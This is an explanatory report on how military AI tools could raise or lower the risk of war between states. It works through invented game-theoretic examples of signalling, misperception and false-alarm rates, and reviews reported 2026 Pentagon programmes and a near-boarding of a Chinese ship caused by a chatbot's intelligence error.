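# Signalling and misperception between states that rely on AI: how to model the risk of escalation

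## How states read each other, and where AI enters

States judge one another from evidence such as troop movements, speeches, satellite images and intercepted messages. Scholars of international relations use the word *signal* for any act or statement by one state from which another draws conclusions about its aims, strength or plans. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to collect signals, interpret them, advise on a response and, in some cases, help carry it out. These tools work faster than human staff, but they make mistakes. Analysts can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out whether a particular tool makes war more or less likely.

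In an invented crisis, a state called Arland moves four divisions to its river border with Borland and announces an exercise. The announcement may be true. Arland may also be trying to scare Borland into giving up a disputed river port, or it may be days away from invading. Borland's leaders can wait, call up reserves, or strike the columns while they are still on the road, and any of these could be a bad mistake.

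Governments around Taiwan faced much the same puzzle in May 2024, when China held exercises shortly after President Lai Ching-te's inauguration. Observers could plausibly read the exercises as political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for conflict, according to Dennis Phua's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

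In a game-theoretic model, Arland and Borland are the *players*. Each has a *type*, which consists of its private aims, strength and willingness to fight. Arland knows its own type, but Borland has to guess it. Willingness to fight is often the hardest part to guess and the most important. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* quotes military scholars who make this point about the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy's main problem was judging Soviet resolve rather than establishing whether there were missiles in Cuba.

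In these models, a *belief* is a probability. Suppose that before any troops move, Borland's analysts imagine 100 possible Arlands. In 60 of them the government is content with things as they are, in 30 it wants the port and will make threats to get it, and in 10 it has decided to invade. The analysts also estimate how often each type of government would move four divisions to the river in a given April.

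| Arland's type | Possible Arlands | Share that would move troops | Arlands that move troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 60 | 20% | 12 |
| Wants the port, makes threats | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Has decided to invade | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Total | 100 | | 36 |

Borland has now seen troops move, so only 36 of the 100 remain possible. Nine of the 36 are invaders, so Borland's belief in an invasion rises from 10% to 25%. This calculation uses *Bayes' rule*, which multiplies the old belief in each type by the chance that this type would have acted as Arland did, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Invaders nearly always move troops first, but three times out of four, troop movements like these don't signal an invasion, because invaders were rare to begin with. The result also depends on the analysts' starting figures, which are guesses.

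Whether 25% is enough to act on depends partly on what Borland expects Arland to do next, and Arland's choice depends in turn on what it expects from Borland. Game theorists therefore look for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player, given its beliefs, can do better by changing only its own strategy. Here, waiting can be an equilibrium if each side expects the other to wait, and so can attacking if each side expects an attack and would rather strike first than second. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the danger in 1960 with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he fears the other is about to shoot for the same reason.

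*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general result that once either side thinks its opponent is likely enough to be the kind that always attacks, the only equilibrium is for both to attack, even if both would have preferred peace.

Borland's precautions are signals too. If Borland calls up reserves, Arland has to fill in its own table about Borland, and the call-up looks threatening. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that fear of the other side's intentions can set off a spiral in which each state escalates in response to the other. This can happen even if neither state acts foolishly. As RSIS's commentary puts it, a prudent precaution can change the situation that leaders are trying to interpret.

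### Why words alone often fail

Arland says that it is only holding an exercise, but an invader would say the same. All 36 remaining Arlands would make this announcement, so all 36 stay possible, and Bayes' rule leaves the belief in an invasion at 25%. Threats have the same problem. If Borland declares that it will fight for the port, Arland has to consider that a Borland unwilling to fight would also gain from declaring this. A signal that is equally easy to send whether it is true or false is called *cheap talk*.

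Cheap talk works when nobody gains by lying. The captains of two warships in a narrow channel can agree by radio which side to pass on, since neither wants a collision. When two states dispute a port, their interests diverge, and a state gains by exaggerating its resolve.

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon used this problem to explain war. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should usually be some division of the disputed thing that both sides would prefer to fighting. They can miss it because each knows its own resolve and strength better than the other does, and each has a reason to misrepresent them to get a better deal.

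A *costly signal* is one that a state with different aims or strength would lose too much by sending. Suppose Arland sends its bridging units and field hospitals back to barracks. This leaves an invader unable to cross the river, but a government on exercise loses only some training. Say that all 12 contented Arlands would do this, along with 7 of the 15 that make threats and 1 of the 9 invaders, which hopes to lull Borland and bring the bridges back later. That leaves 20 possible Arlands, one of them an invader, so Borland's estimate of the probability of an invasion drops from 25% to 5%.

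The expense alone would not have reassured Borland, because an Arland planning to invade would have been just as willing to spend the same money on sending more tanks to the river. Researchers sort costly signals into four kinds, by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost can be recovered, but every kind requires the signal to cost one type of sender more than another.

### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

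In this story, Borland saw the troops correctly but could not tell what their presence meant. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish that difficulty from two others that people often confuse with it in everyday language.

*Mistrust* is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. In ancient Greece, for example, Sparta did not know whether the leaders of Athens wanted to dominate the Peloponnese, or how strong the Athenian navy was. Borland's figures of 60, 30 and 10 express its mistrust numerically.

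*Misperception* is imperfect observation of what an adversary has done. For example, a junior Athenian commander or an ally might have acted more aggressively than the leaders in Athens wanted, and Sparta might have mistaken the act for Athenian policy. Similarly, Borland would misperceive Arland if its satellites showed four Arland divisions where there were two.

*Misunderstanding* is uncertainty about what the adversary has perceived, or about how much it now trusts you. Suppose Athens builds ships that it regards as upholding the status quo, and assumes Sparta sees them the same way, but Sparta sees preparations for aggression. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite the visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, as a modern example. Most Americans thought the visit was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a serious escalation. A state that does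 not know how its rival has interpreted its actions has no reason to explain them, and will probably mistake the rival's response for an unprovoked move.

The older literature uses these words differently. Jervis put "misperception" in the title of his 1976 book, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that he wrote mostly about psychology and what they call mistrust. They reserve "misperception" for garbled readings of a rival's *acts*, though they concede that garbled readings of its *type* could reasonably count too. The narrower usage is useful for AI because software that miscounts tanks and software that misjudges a government's aims fail in different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

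### The four places where AI enters

The clearest examples are American because the Pentagon has published a good deal about its own programmes. Other states are also adopting military AI. RSIS mentions a Singaporean command with its own AI centre, and trials of autonomous systems in 2024 by Australia, Britain and the United States under their AUKUS pact.

The main American document is the AI Acceleration Strategy, a six-page memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), it was the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set up seven "pace-setting projects", several of which involve steps between receiving a signal and responding to it.

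**Collecting data.** Palantir's Maven Smart System merges sensor feeds, intelligence and other data streams for commanders, and helps detect and track objects. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The growth coincided with the war against Iran. The head of the Pentagon's AI office said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that war. That is about one target every four minutes. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. An error at this stage is a misperception in the strict sense, because the state has the facts of its rival's conduct wrong.

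**Interpreting it.** Maven does some of this as well, but much interpretation happens when an analyst writes an assessment, perhaps now with a chatbot open. GenAI.mil, another of the seven projects, gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes its expansion beyond Google's Gemini, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a senior official's figure for its use. The platform serves everyday work and is not a warning system, but a chatbot's mistake can still reach senior decision-makers. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays an account from CNN's sources of a misread cargo that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship.

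**Advising leaders.** The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. It uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into structured options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* lists US Pacific Command among the partners, so the tool could well be available in a crisis with China. Commanders would still make the decision, but they would be choosing from options the software had selected. Phua worries that systems can produce options in seconds while leaders need much longer to weigh competing explanations, consult allies and consider how the other side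 will see a response.

**Carrying out decisions.** The public evidence is thinnest at this stage. The strategy's Swarm Forge project pairs elite combat units with technology firms to test new ways of fighting with and against AI, and the Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* mentions "AI-powered swarms". The Pentagon also wants an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. That command does not exist yet, and Congress would have to authorise it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target for an initial capability.

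Project Grant is also relevant to how states send signals. Hegseth's memorandum describes it as moving deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results", but does not explain how anyone would know whether a rival had interpreted the pressure as intended.

The adoption figures come from officials who are promoting the tools, and they measure how much the tools are used, not how often they are wrong. The strategy strongly favours speed. Hegseth wrote that "speed wins", that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", and that new commercial models should reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. He ordered monthly reports on how fast the projects deploy, but the memorandum sets no target for error rates. This makes crises harder to model, because a tool's record with one AI model may not hold for the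 next, and international crises are too rare to build up a new record each time.

Rival states know even less. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) found in November that the Pentagon's AI office, by then renamed the Super Intelligence Office, had removed most of its leaders from its website, and that spokespersons would not confirm who ran the Maven programme. Such secrecy is normal for a military, but it means that a foreign government has to guess how the American system interprets its moves, which is misunderstanding in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's sense.

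AI could also make escalation less likely. If Borland had software that could reliably tell an exercise from an invasion, its 25% estimate would fall close to zero in most Aprils and it would not call up its reserves. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that algorithms that reduce uncertainty are likely to support deterrence, and that much of the writing on AI and "flash wars" made claims that had never been tested. In 2023 CSIS ran crisis games with 29 experienced national security professionals. It told one group how far a fictional nuclear rival had adopted AI and did not tell the other. In the opening round it found no statistically significant difference between the groups' choices.

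That is weak evidence of safety, because with 29 players only a very large difference would have shown up, and the players were judging a rival's AI, not relying on one of their own. Their discussions are more informative than the test. They wanted to send extra reconnaissance aircraft to see what the rival was doing, and some worried that the rival's automated warning systems would classify the flights as escalation. The same flights could reassure the government that sent them and alarm the other. Whether a tool of this kind raises or lowers the risk of war therefore depends on both states, and a model has to include both.

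## Choosing the game that fits the crisis

A modeller first has to decide which game Arland and Borland are playing, and this choice can determine the model's result before any numbers are chosen. Most work on international crises uses one of three games.

In the *security dilemma*, both states prefer peace to war, but each will attack if it fears the other enough. Modellers use it to ask whether fear alone could start a war. In *crisis bargaining*, both states want the same thing, such as the river port. One offers a settlement, and the other accepts it or fights. Modellers use this game to ask whether the states will miss a deal that both would have preferred to war. In a *deterrence* game, one state would gain from attacking if nobody punished it, and the other threatens to retaliate. Here modellers ask whether the threat will prevent the attack.

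Outside observers can see some of the facts that determine which game fits. If diplomats are exchanging draft maps of the port, there is something to divide, and a bargaining game fits. If neither government has demanded anything, but each has forces that would do far better by striking first, such as bombers parked in the open or divisions strung out along a road, the security dilemma fits better. Deterrence fits when one government has announced a claim or already tried to seize something, while the other is content with the status quo and has said how it would respond.

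Many crises have features of all three. Arland may want the port, its columns are exposed on the road, and Borland can threaten to retaliate. The modeller can then choose a game based on what the AI tool does. Software that counts troops mainly affects how much each side fears a surprise attack, so the security dilemma is the natural place to start. Software that estimates how long a rival could keep fighting affects what each side will accept in bargaining. Software that traces a cyberattack to its source matters most for deterrence, because a threat to retaliate means little if the defender can't tell whom to hit.

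### When firmness makes things worse

Modelling a crisis with the wrong game can lead to exactly the wrong advice. Jervis's 1976 book contrasted two accounts of how states blunder into war, which scholars now call the spiral model and the deterrence model. MIT OpenCourseWare's 2017 course notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compare the two.

In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival, expecting it to behave better. The rival becomes frightened or angry and grows more aggressive. The first government decides that its punishment was too mild and adds more, until two states with only minor differences are close to war. The security dilemma is the game-theoretic version of this model. In the deterrence model, a government makes a concession, again expecting better behaviour, but the rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the first government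 finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it, goes too far and sets off a war.

People who believe the first story will recommend conciliation, while those who believe the second will recommend threats. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024) gives the usual examples. Before the First World War, Germany built up its navy to deter Britain from acting against German interests, and Britain responded with more ships and closer ties to France. At Munich in 1938, Neville Chamberlain gave in over the Sudetenland, and Hitler concluded that Britain would not fight for its allies. The same disagreement arose in April 2024, when Israel answered an Iranian attack with a limited strike near Isfahan. Israel's allies were relieved, but hardliners in the Israeli cabinet complained that such a small strike would embolden Iran.

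Jervis answered that it depends on the rival's aims. A state content with the status quo will accept a compromise and take a threat as proof that it is in danger, while a state that wants to overturn the status quo will take the compromise as weakness. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes add that concessions are riskier when the rival's claim is illegitimate, when the rival is strong, and when what is conceded would make it stronger still. They also point out that some aggressors don't see themselves as aggressors. Conciliation may be safer with them, because they aren't probing for weakness and will be shocked by resistance.

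The most important of these tests concerns the rival's type, which Borland's analysts can't see, so a modeller should run the same tool through both games. If a warning system makes war less likely in the deterrence game but more likely in the security dilemma, its buyers should know that the case for it rests on a guess about Arland's aims.

### The security dilemma in numbers

Acemoglu and Wolitzky use a version with two types of state. A *normal* state prefers mutual peace to any other outcome. A *bad* state attacks no matter what its rival does. Both states choose at the same time. A normal state's payoffs are as follows.

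| | Rival stays peaceful | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay peaceful** | 1 | −*l* |
| **Attack** | *g* | 0 |

Mutual peace is worth 1 and mutual war 0, which fixes the scale. The *first-strike advantage*, *g*, is what a state gets from attacking a peaceful rival. It is less than 1, so a normal state doesn't want to attack a rival it trusts. The *second-strike disadvantage*, *l*, is how much worse it is to be caught unprepared than to fight an ordinary war. Suppose *g* is 0.5 and *l* is 2.

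Suppose Borland is normal and believes that Arland is bad with probability *p*. It expects a normal Arland to stay peaceful. Borland's average payoffs are then:

- from staying peaceful: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−*l*)
- from attacking: (1 − *p*) × *g* + *p* × 0

Staying peaceful is at least as good when (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*) ≥ *p* × *l*. The left side is what Borland would throw away by attacking a normal Arland, and the right side is what it would lose by trusting a bad one. Rearranging gives the condition for peace:

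*p* ≤ (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*)

With the figures above, the limit is 0.5 / 2.5, or 20%.

After Arland's troops moved in April, Borland put the chance of an invasion at 25%. If Arland counts as bad only when it plans to invade, staying peaceful is worth 0.25 to Borland and attacking is worth 0.375. So Borland attacks, even though it wants peace and thinks Arland probably isn't planning to invade. If Arland sends its bridging units home and the estimate drops to 5%, staying peaceful is worth 0.85 and attacking only 0.475.

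The states avoid war only if both their estimates are under the limit. Suppose Arland is certain that Borland is normal, but knows that Borland's estimate is 25%. Arland can work out that Borland's doubts about it will lead Borland to attack, so Arland attacks too.

A calculation also illustrates Jervis's warning about firmness. Suppose Arland is normal and puts the chance that Borland is bad at 15%, safely below the limit. Borland then calls up its reserves to deter an invasion. If 90% of bad Borlands and 40% of normal ones would do this, Bayes' rule raises Arland's estimate to 28%, so a call-up that might have stopped an aggressor gives a normal but nervous Arland a reason to attack.

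Peace isn't guaranteed even when both states are under the limit. If Borland expects even a normal Arland to attack, it gets −2 by staying peaceful and 0 by attacking, so it attacks. Arland reasons the same way. Mutual attack is therefore an equilibrium at every level of mistrust, including zero. Below 20% there is also a peaceful equilibrium, but the game doesn't determine which of the two the states will reach.

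The limit depends heavily on what surprise is worth.

| First-strike advantage *g* | Second-strike disadvantage *l* | Highest *p* that allows peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 10% |

Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 more than halves the limit, even if nobody's intentions change. Even a targeting system that made no errors could lower the limit by making surprise attacks more effective. Bunkers and dispersed airfields raise the limit by reducing *l*.

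Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, distinguishes two ways a first-mover advantage can cause war. In an opportunistic war, a state attacks because striking first will bring victory. In a pre-emptive war, it attacks because it fears the other side is about to; his examples include Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. The security dilemma covers only the pre-emptive kind. Once *g* rises above 1, Borland would rather attack a peaceful Arland than stay at peace, so the modeller should switch to a deterrence game.

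At the other extreme, if a war would go the same way no matter who started it, *g* and *l* are both zero and the limit is 100%. Kydd (1997) likewise notes in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* that security seekers risk fighting each other only if striking first brings some advantage.

More destructive wars raise the limit, provided that surprise doesn't also become more valuable. If the gap between peace and war doubles while the gains and losses from surprise stay the same, *g* falls to 0.25, *l* falls to 1, and the limit rises to 43%.

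Analysts can roughly estimate *g* and *l* from geography, tactics and weapons. Mistrust is harder to measure. Acemoglu and Wolitzky link it to past violence, citing research in which exposure to conflict in Africa before colonial rule predicted more conflict and less trust after it. But that research concerns how people regard one another, and Borland could not use it to determine whether *p* is 15% or 25%, a difference that is decisive when the limit is 20%.

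### How often peaceful states fight each other

Many writers have blamed spirals on psychology. Leaders underestimate how threatening their own conduct looks and assume that the rival knows they are harmless, so they mistake its reaction for hostility. Kydd showed that spirals can occur without these biases. In his model of an arms race, perfectly rational states become more afraid when a rival builds weapons. Weak states, and states that stand to lose a lot from an arms race or a war, are the most likely to hold back to show that they mean no harm.

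Kydd nevertheless doubted that this explains many wars. In a model from his 2005 book, each state receives a fallible clue about the other's type before choosing whether to attack. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote his conclusion that "tragic spirals", which occur between states that only want security, are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts", especially as information improves.

An invented example with 100 pairs of states shows why. Each state has a 10% chance of being bad, so on average 19 pairs include at least one bad state, and all of these go to war. In the other 81 pairs, both states are normal. Every normal state gets a clue about its rival that is right 95% of the time, while *g* stays at 0.5 and *l* at 2. Normal states attack if the clue indicates that the rival is bad and stay peaceful if it indicates that the rival is normal. In about 8 of the 81 normal pairs, at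 least one side gets a false warning and attacks, so about 30% of all wars are tragic. If the clues are right 99% of the time, the share drops to about 8%.

Without any clues, the result can reverse. If a quarter of states are bad and everyone knows it, the normal ones attack too, and 56% of the wars are between two normal states. Kydd's claim therefore depends on how good each state's information is, which AI tools could improve or worsen. The claim also applies only to a single encounter. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when states meet repeatedly, tragic conflict can remain common even if misperceptions become very rare.

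### Evidence from past crises

Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Escalation?*, looked for the spiral and deterrence models in 475 international crises from the past century. Expert coders and a language model went through a short written history of each crisis, sentence by sentence, and recorded what each state said and did, which produced 15,487 events. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict how many more steps a crisis would last, given what had happened so far, and tested it on crises left out of the training data. They counted an act as escalatory if it was associated with a longer crisis.

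Douglass and colleagues found support for neither model in its classic form. Mobilisations, weapons tests and ultimatums tended to come before longer crises, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a show of resolve makes rivals back down. But attacks and battles went with somewhat shorter crises, which is hard to explain with the spiral model. The strongest sign of a long crisis was a new military alliance. The researchers think bargaining models fit better, because fighting shows both sides who is likely to win, while a new alliance makes that harder to judge.

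However, their measure counts a crisis that ends in a quick conquest as one that de-escalated, so a spiral that led to a short, decisive war would look like evidence against the spiral model. The findings are also correlations, as the researchers stress. Crises with mediation tend to be shorter, but mediators may arrive when a crisis is already winding down. The study is a good reason not to treat either model as a general rule, and Jervis didn't treat them that way either. It also found that states usually escalate when their rival escalates and ease off when it eases off. The security dilemma would produce that pattern, but other games could too.

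Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, examined the first three moves in 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. When a state opened a crisis without violence, its rival was more likely to respond without violence if the first state had a large military budget or many allies. Their explanation is that restraint by a strong state doesn't look like weakness. There were exceptions, such as in 2008, when Georgia answered a Russian troop movement in South Ossetia by mobilising and declaring war. Only 5 of the 18 predictions they tested held up, and with so many tests, one of the five could well be due to chance.

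Deterrence games have done well when applied to a narrower set of crises. Signorino and Tarar (2006) turned one into a statistical model and fitted it to past cases in which a potential attacker threatened a state under another's protection. The model correctly predicted more than 96% of the potential attackers' actions. That figure measures how well the model fits those cases, which earlier researchers had picked because they involved deterrence. It suggests that the game works for crises of that kind, but it is little evidence about crises in general.

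More data may not show why some confrontations become full crises. *Tipping Points* (Chen et al., 2022) names four obstacles to finding out statistically. Cases are few, good data are scarce, states' behaviour is partly unpredictable because each is trying to outguess the other, and states have good reason to avoid wasteful conflict. Leaders who see that a situation is dangerous will often step back from it, so the visible dangers explain less than one would expect.

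### Treating a state as one person

All these games treat a state as a *unitary actor*, a single decision-maker that knows what it wants and chooses the best way to get it. Real governments are not like that. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* notes two other explanations that scholars have offered. Leaders may irrationally neglect the costs of war or misunderstand how their actions will lead to it, or they may order wars whose costs fall on soldiers and citizens. Allies and voters also seem to matter. Beardsley and colleagues found that the state that had started a crisis was more likely to answer restraint with restraint if it had a strong human rights record, or an ally with many other allies to protect.

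A modeller can fit some of this into the existing games. A leader who won't personally suffer in a war has different payoffs from one who will, and a commander who opens fire without orders is a source of misperception. Divided governments are harder to model. Suppose one AI tool leads Borland's intelligence service to put the chance of an invasion at 5%, while another leads the air force to put it at 25%. Borland then has no single *p* to compare with the 20% limit, and the decision may depend on whose briefing the prime minister hears last. The modeller could make the two agencies separate players, but the game would be harder to solve and would need more guesses.

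Having only two types is also a simplification, because it omits the Arlands that would threaten Borland to get the port but would not invade. These are the largest group among the Arlands that moved troops, and a bargaining game models them better.

The main defence of simple models is that they make it possible to compare crises. *Framing an analytic narrative: a tale of three crises* (2025) applies one general, "off-the-shelf" model to three crises (over Bosnia in 1908–1909, before the outbreak of war in 1914, and over Cuba in 1962) and argues that this helps isolate what made the cases differ. An account built around the personalities and railway timetables of 1914 might explain that summer better but would be little help with Cuba. This argument is fairly strong for AI tools, because a defence ministry has to judge a warning system years before the crisis in which it will matter, without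 knowing who will be in office.

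## Adding an AI that can misread

Suppose Borland's defence ministry buys a warning system that takes in satellite images and radio traffic from the border and gives the government one of two readings, hostile or harmless. In the simple security dilemma, both states choose at the same time and neither sees what the other is doing. In this version, Arland acts first, by staying peaceful or starting an attack. The software reads that act, and then Borland's leaders decide whether to strike.

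Two numbers describe the software. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless acts that it reads as hostile, and the *miss rate* is the share of hostile acts that it reads as harmless. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. If 90% of Arland's acts are harmless, a program that labels every act harmless is 90% accurate but misses every hostile act.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse this game with a reader that raises false alarms but never misses an attack. Real software also misses attacks, so the example below adds a miss rate of 10%. Each state has a 10% chance of being bad, the first-strike advantage *g* is 0.5, and the second-strike disadvantage *l* is 2. A normal Borland therefore stays peaceful as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is 20% or less. All these numbers are illustrative. Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider the real rate of misperception poorly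 understood. They speculate that errors are more common between societies with little shared history, or when the acts are covert or take place in computer networks.

### How much an alarm tells Borland

Of 100 possible Arlands, ten are bad and attack, and the software catches nine of them. The other 90 are normal and stay peaceful, but at a false alarm rate of 10%, the software flags nine of those as well. Nine of the 18 alarms are real, so an alarm means a 50% chance that Arland is attacking.

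Since 50% is over the 20% limit, Borland strikes. Staying peaceful after an alarm is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, while striking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. If the reading is "harmless", only one of the 82 remaining Arlands is an attacker (about 1%), so Borland stays peaceful.

So a machine that is right nine times out of ten, about attackers and peaceful states alike, produces alarms that are right half the time. Given their payoffs, Borland's leaders still do better by acting on these alarms, although half of their strikes will hit a peaceful state.

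### When a peaceful first move stops paying

A normal Arland wants peace, but it has to think about how Borland's machine will read it. There is a 10% chance that Borland is bad and will attack whatever happens. A normal Borland will strike if the alarm sounds. Writing *f* for the false alarm rate, Arland's average payoffs are:

- from staying peaceful: 0.9 × [(1 − *f*) × 1 + *f* × (−2)] + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 − 2.7*f*
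- from attacking: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045

The second line is small because Arland gains from attacking only if Borland is normal and the machine misses the attack. In every other case, Borland fights back and Arland gets the war payoff of zero.

At a false alarm rate of 10%, staying peaceful is worth 0.43 and Arland has no reason to attack. The payoffs from staying peaceful and attacking are equal when 2.7*f* = 0.655, or when *f* is about 24%. Above that rate, the risk of being struck by mistake is so high that Arland would rather attack first, even though it still prefers peace to war.

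If the software gets worse still, Borland should ignore its alarms. For every 100 possible Arlands, there are nine real alarms and 90 × *f* false ones. When *f* is 40%, there are 36 false alarms, so an alarm means a 20% chance of attack, which is exactly the limit. Above 40%, Borland is right to ignore the alarm, provided it expects a normal Arland to stay peaceful. A normal Arland can then safely stay peaceful, because a false alarm no longer has any consequences.

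| False alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real, if normal states are peaceful | Borland's best response to an alarm | Result when both states are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | Strike | War in 1% of cases |
| 10% | 50% | Strike | War in 10% of cases |
| 20% | 33% | Strike | War in 20% of cases |
| 30% | 25% | Strike | Arland attacks first, so always war |
| 45% | 18% | Ignore it | Peace |

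The most dangerous machine in this table is the one at 30%, because it is informative enough for Borland to act on but wrong often enough to make Arland give up hope of peace. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention a similar effect in their own version, under the name "so-so signals are worst", and credit it to James Fearon. For a defence ministry, this means that improving a poor tool can do harm. In this example, moving from 45% to 30% turns peace into war, even though the software is better by any ordinary test.

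The peaceful result at 45% also depends on Borland knowing that the false alarm rate is 45%. If Borland believes its supplier's figure of 10%, it will strike, and if Arland expects this, Arland will attack first. The Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models leaves little time to find out the true rate.

Moving in turn does have one advantage over choosing at the same time. When both states choose at once, each may attack only because it expects the other to. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this cannot happen when the states move in turn, if mistrust is low and the reader never misses an attack. A "harmless" reading then proves that Arland has stayed peaceful, so Arland can choose peace and expect Borland to do the same. With *g* at 0.5 and *l* at 2, they find that moving in turn makes peace easier to sustain if the false alarm rate is below about 17%.

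A miss rate above zero weakens that result. If Borland is convinced that even a normal Arland will attack, it will dismiss a "harmless" reading as a miss and strike anyway, and Arland, expecting this, will attack. But with both error rates at 10%, Borland would overrule a "harmless" reading only if it thought that at least about two in three normal Arlands would attack. When the states choose at the same time and Borland has no machine, it would strike if it thought that just one in nine would.

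### Who gains from the machine

Without any warning system, both states are under the limit of 20% and can stay at peace, unless one of them is bad. Borland still has good reason to buy the software, as its average payoff shows. The figures below assume that both states are normal, that neither is sure the other is normal, and that Borland strikes whenever it gets an alarm.

| | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Borland's payoff | Arland's payoff | Chance that Borland strikes a peaceful Arland |
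|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | – | – | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0% |
| Sensitive setting | 10% | 10% | 0.835 | 0.430 | 10% |
| Cautious setting | 2% | 30% | 0.831 | 0.646 | 2% |

The sensitive setting benefits Borland because an attacker rarely catches it unprepared, but it exposes Arland to the risk of a strike it did nothing to provoke. If Borland is normal, the share of encounters that end in violence rises from 10%, when only bad Arlands start it, to 19%. A purchasing office that tested the tool only for its value to Borland would be right, by that measure, to approve it.

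The cautious setting uses the same kind of software with a stricter rule about what counts as hostile. It misses three times as many attacks, but Borland's payoff hardly changes, and the risk of a mistaken strike falls by four-fifths. Designers usually have to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer misses, and here the choice matters far more to Arland than to Borland. Borland also has a reason to care, because Arland is more likely to attack when it is nervous.

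### The Chinese ship

A false alarm of this kind seems to have reached the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They described an intelligence report that had circulated across the armed forces and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

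The report began when an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), that intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined it with public information and classified intercepts from government databases, and concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

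The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts that commanders took the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence. They found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation and the ship continued its voyage.

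All of this comes from four people who spoke to CNN anonymously. In summarising CNN's story, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) attributes the preparations for boarding to two of the four, while ynet attributes them to all four. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false", which is hard to check because CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The same source said that the episode "almost started a war", which is one person's judgement of what China would have done. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or built for the government. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not answer CNN's questions.

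Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, soon responded to the story by writing to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) describes their letter, which asks for inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to investigate. The senators wanted to know about the ship, about a strike in the Iranian city of Minab for which an AI targeting platform had reportedly used outdated map data, and about any other serious failures the government had not disclosed. They were especially worried about intelligence errors that could prompt military action "against a nuclear-armed adversary". The letter adds political weight to CNN's account, but it provides no new evidence because it relies on press reports for both incidents.

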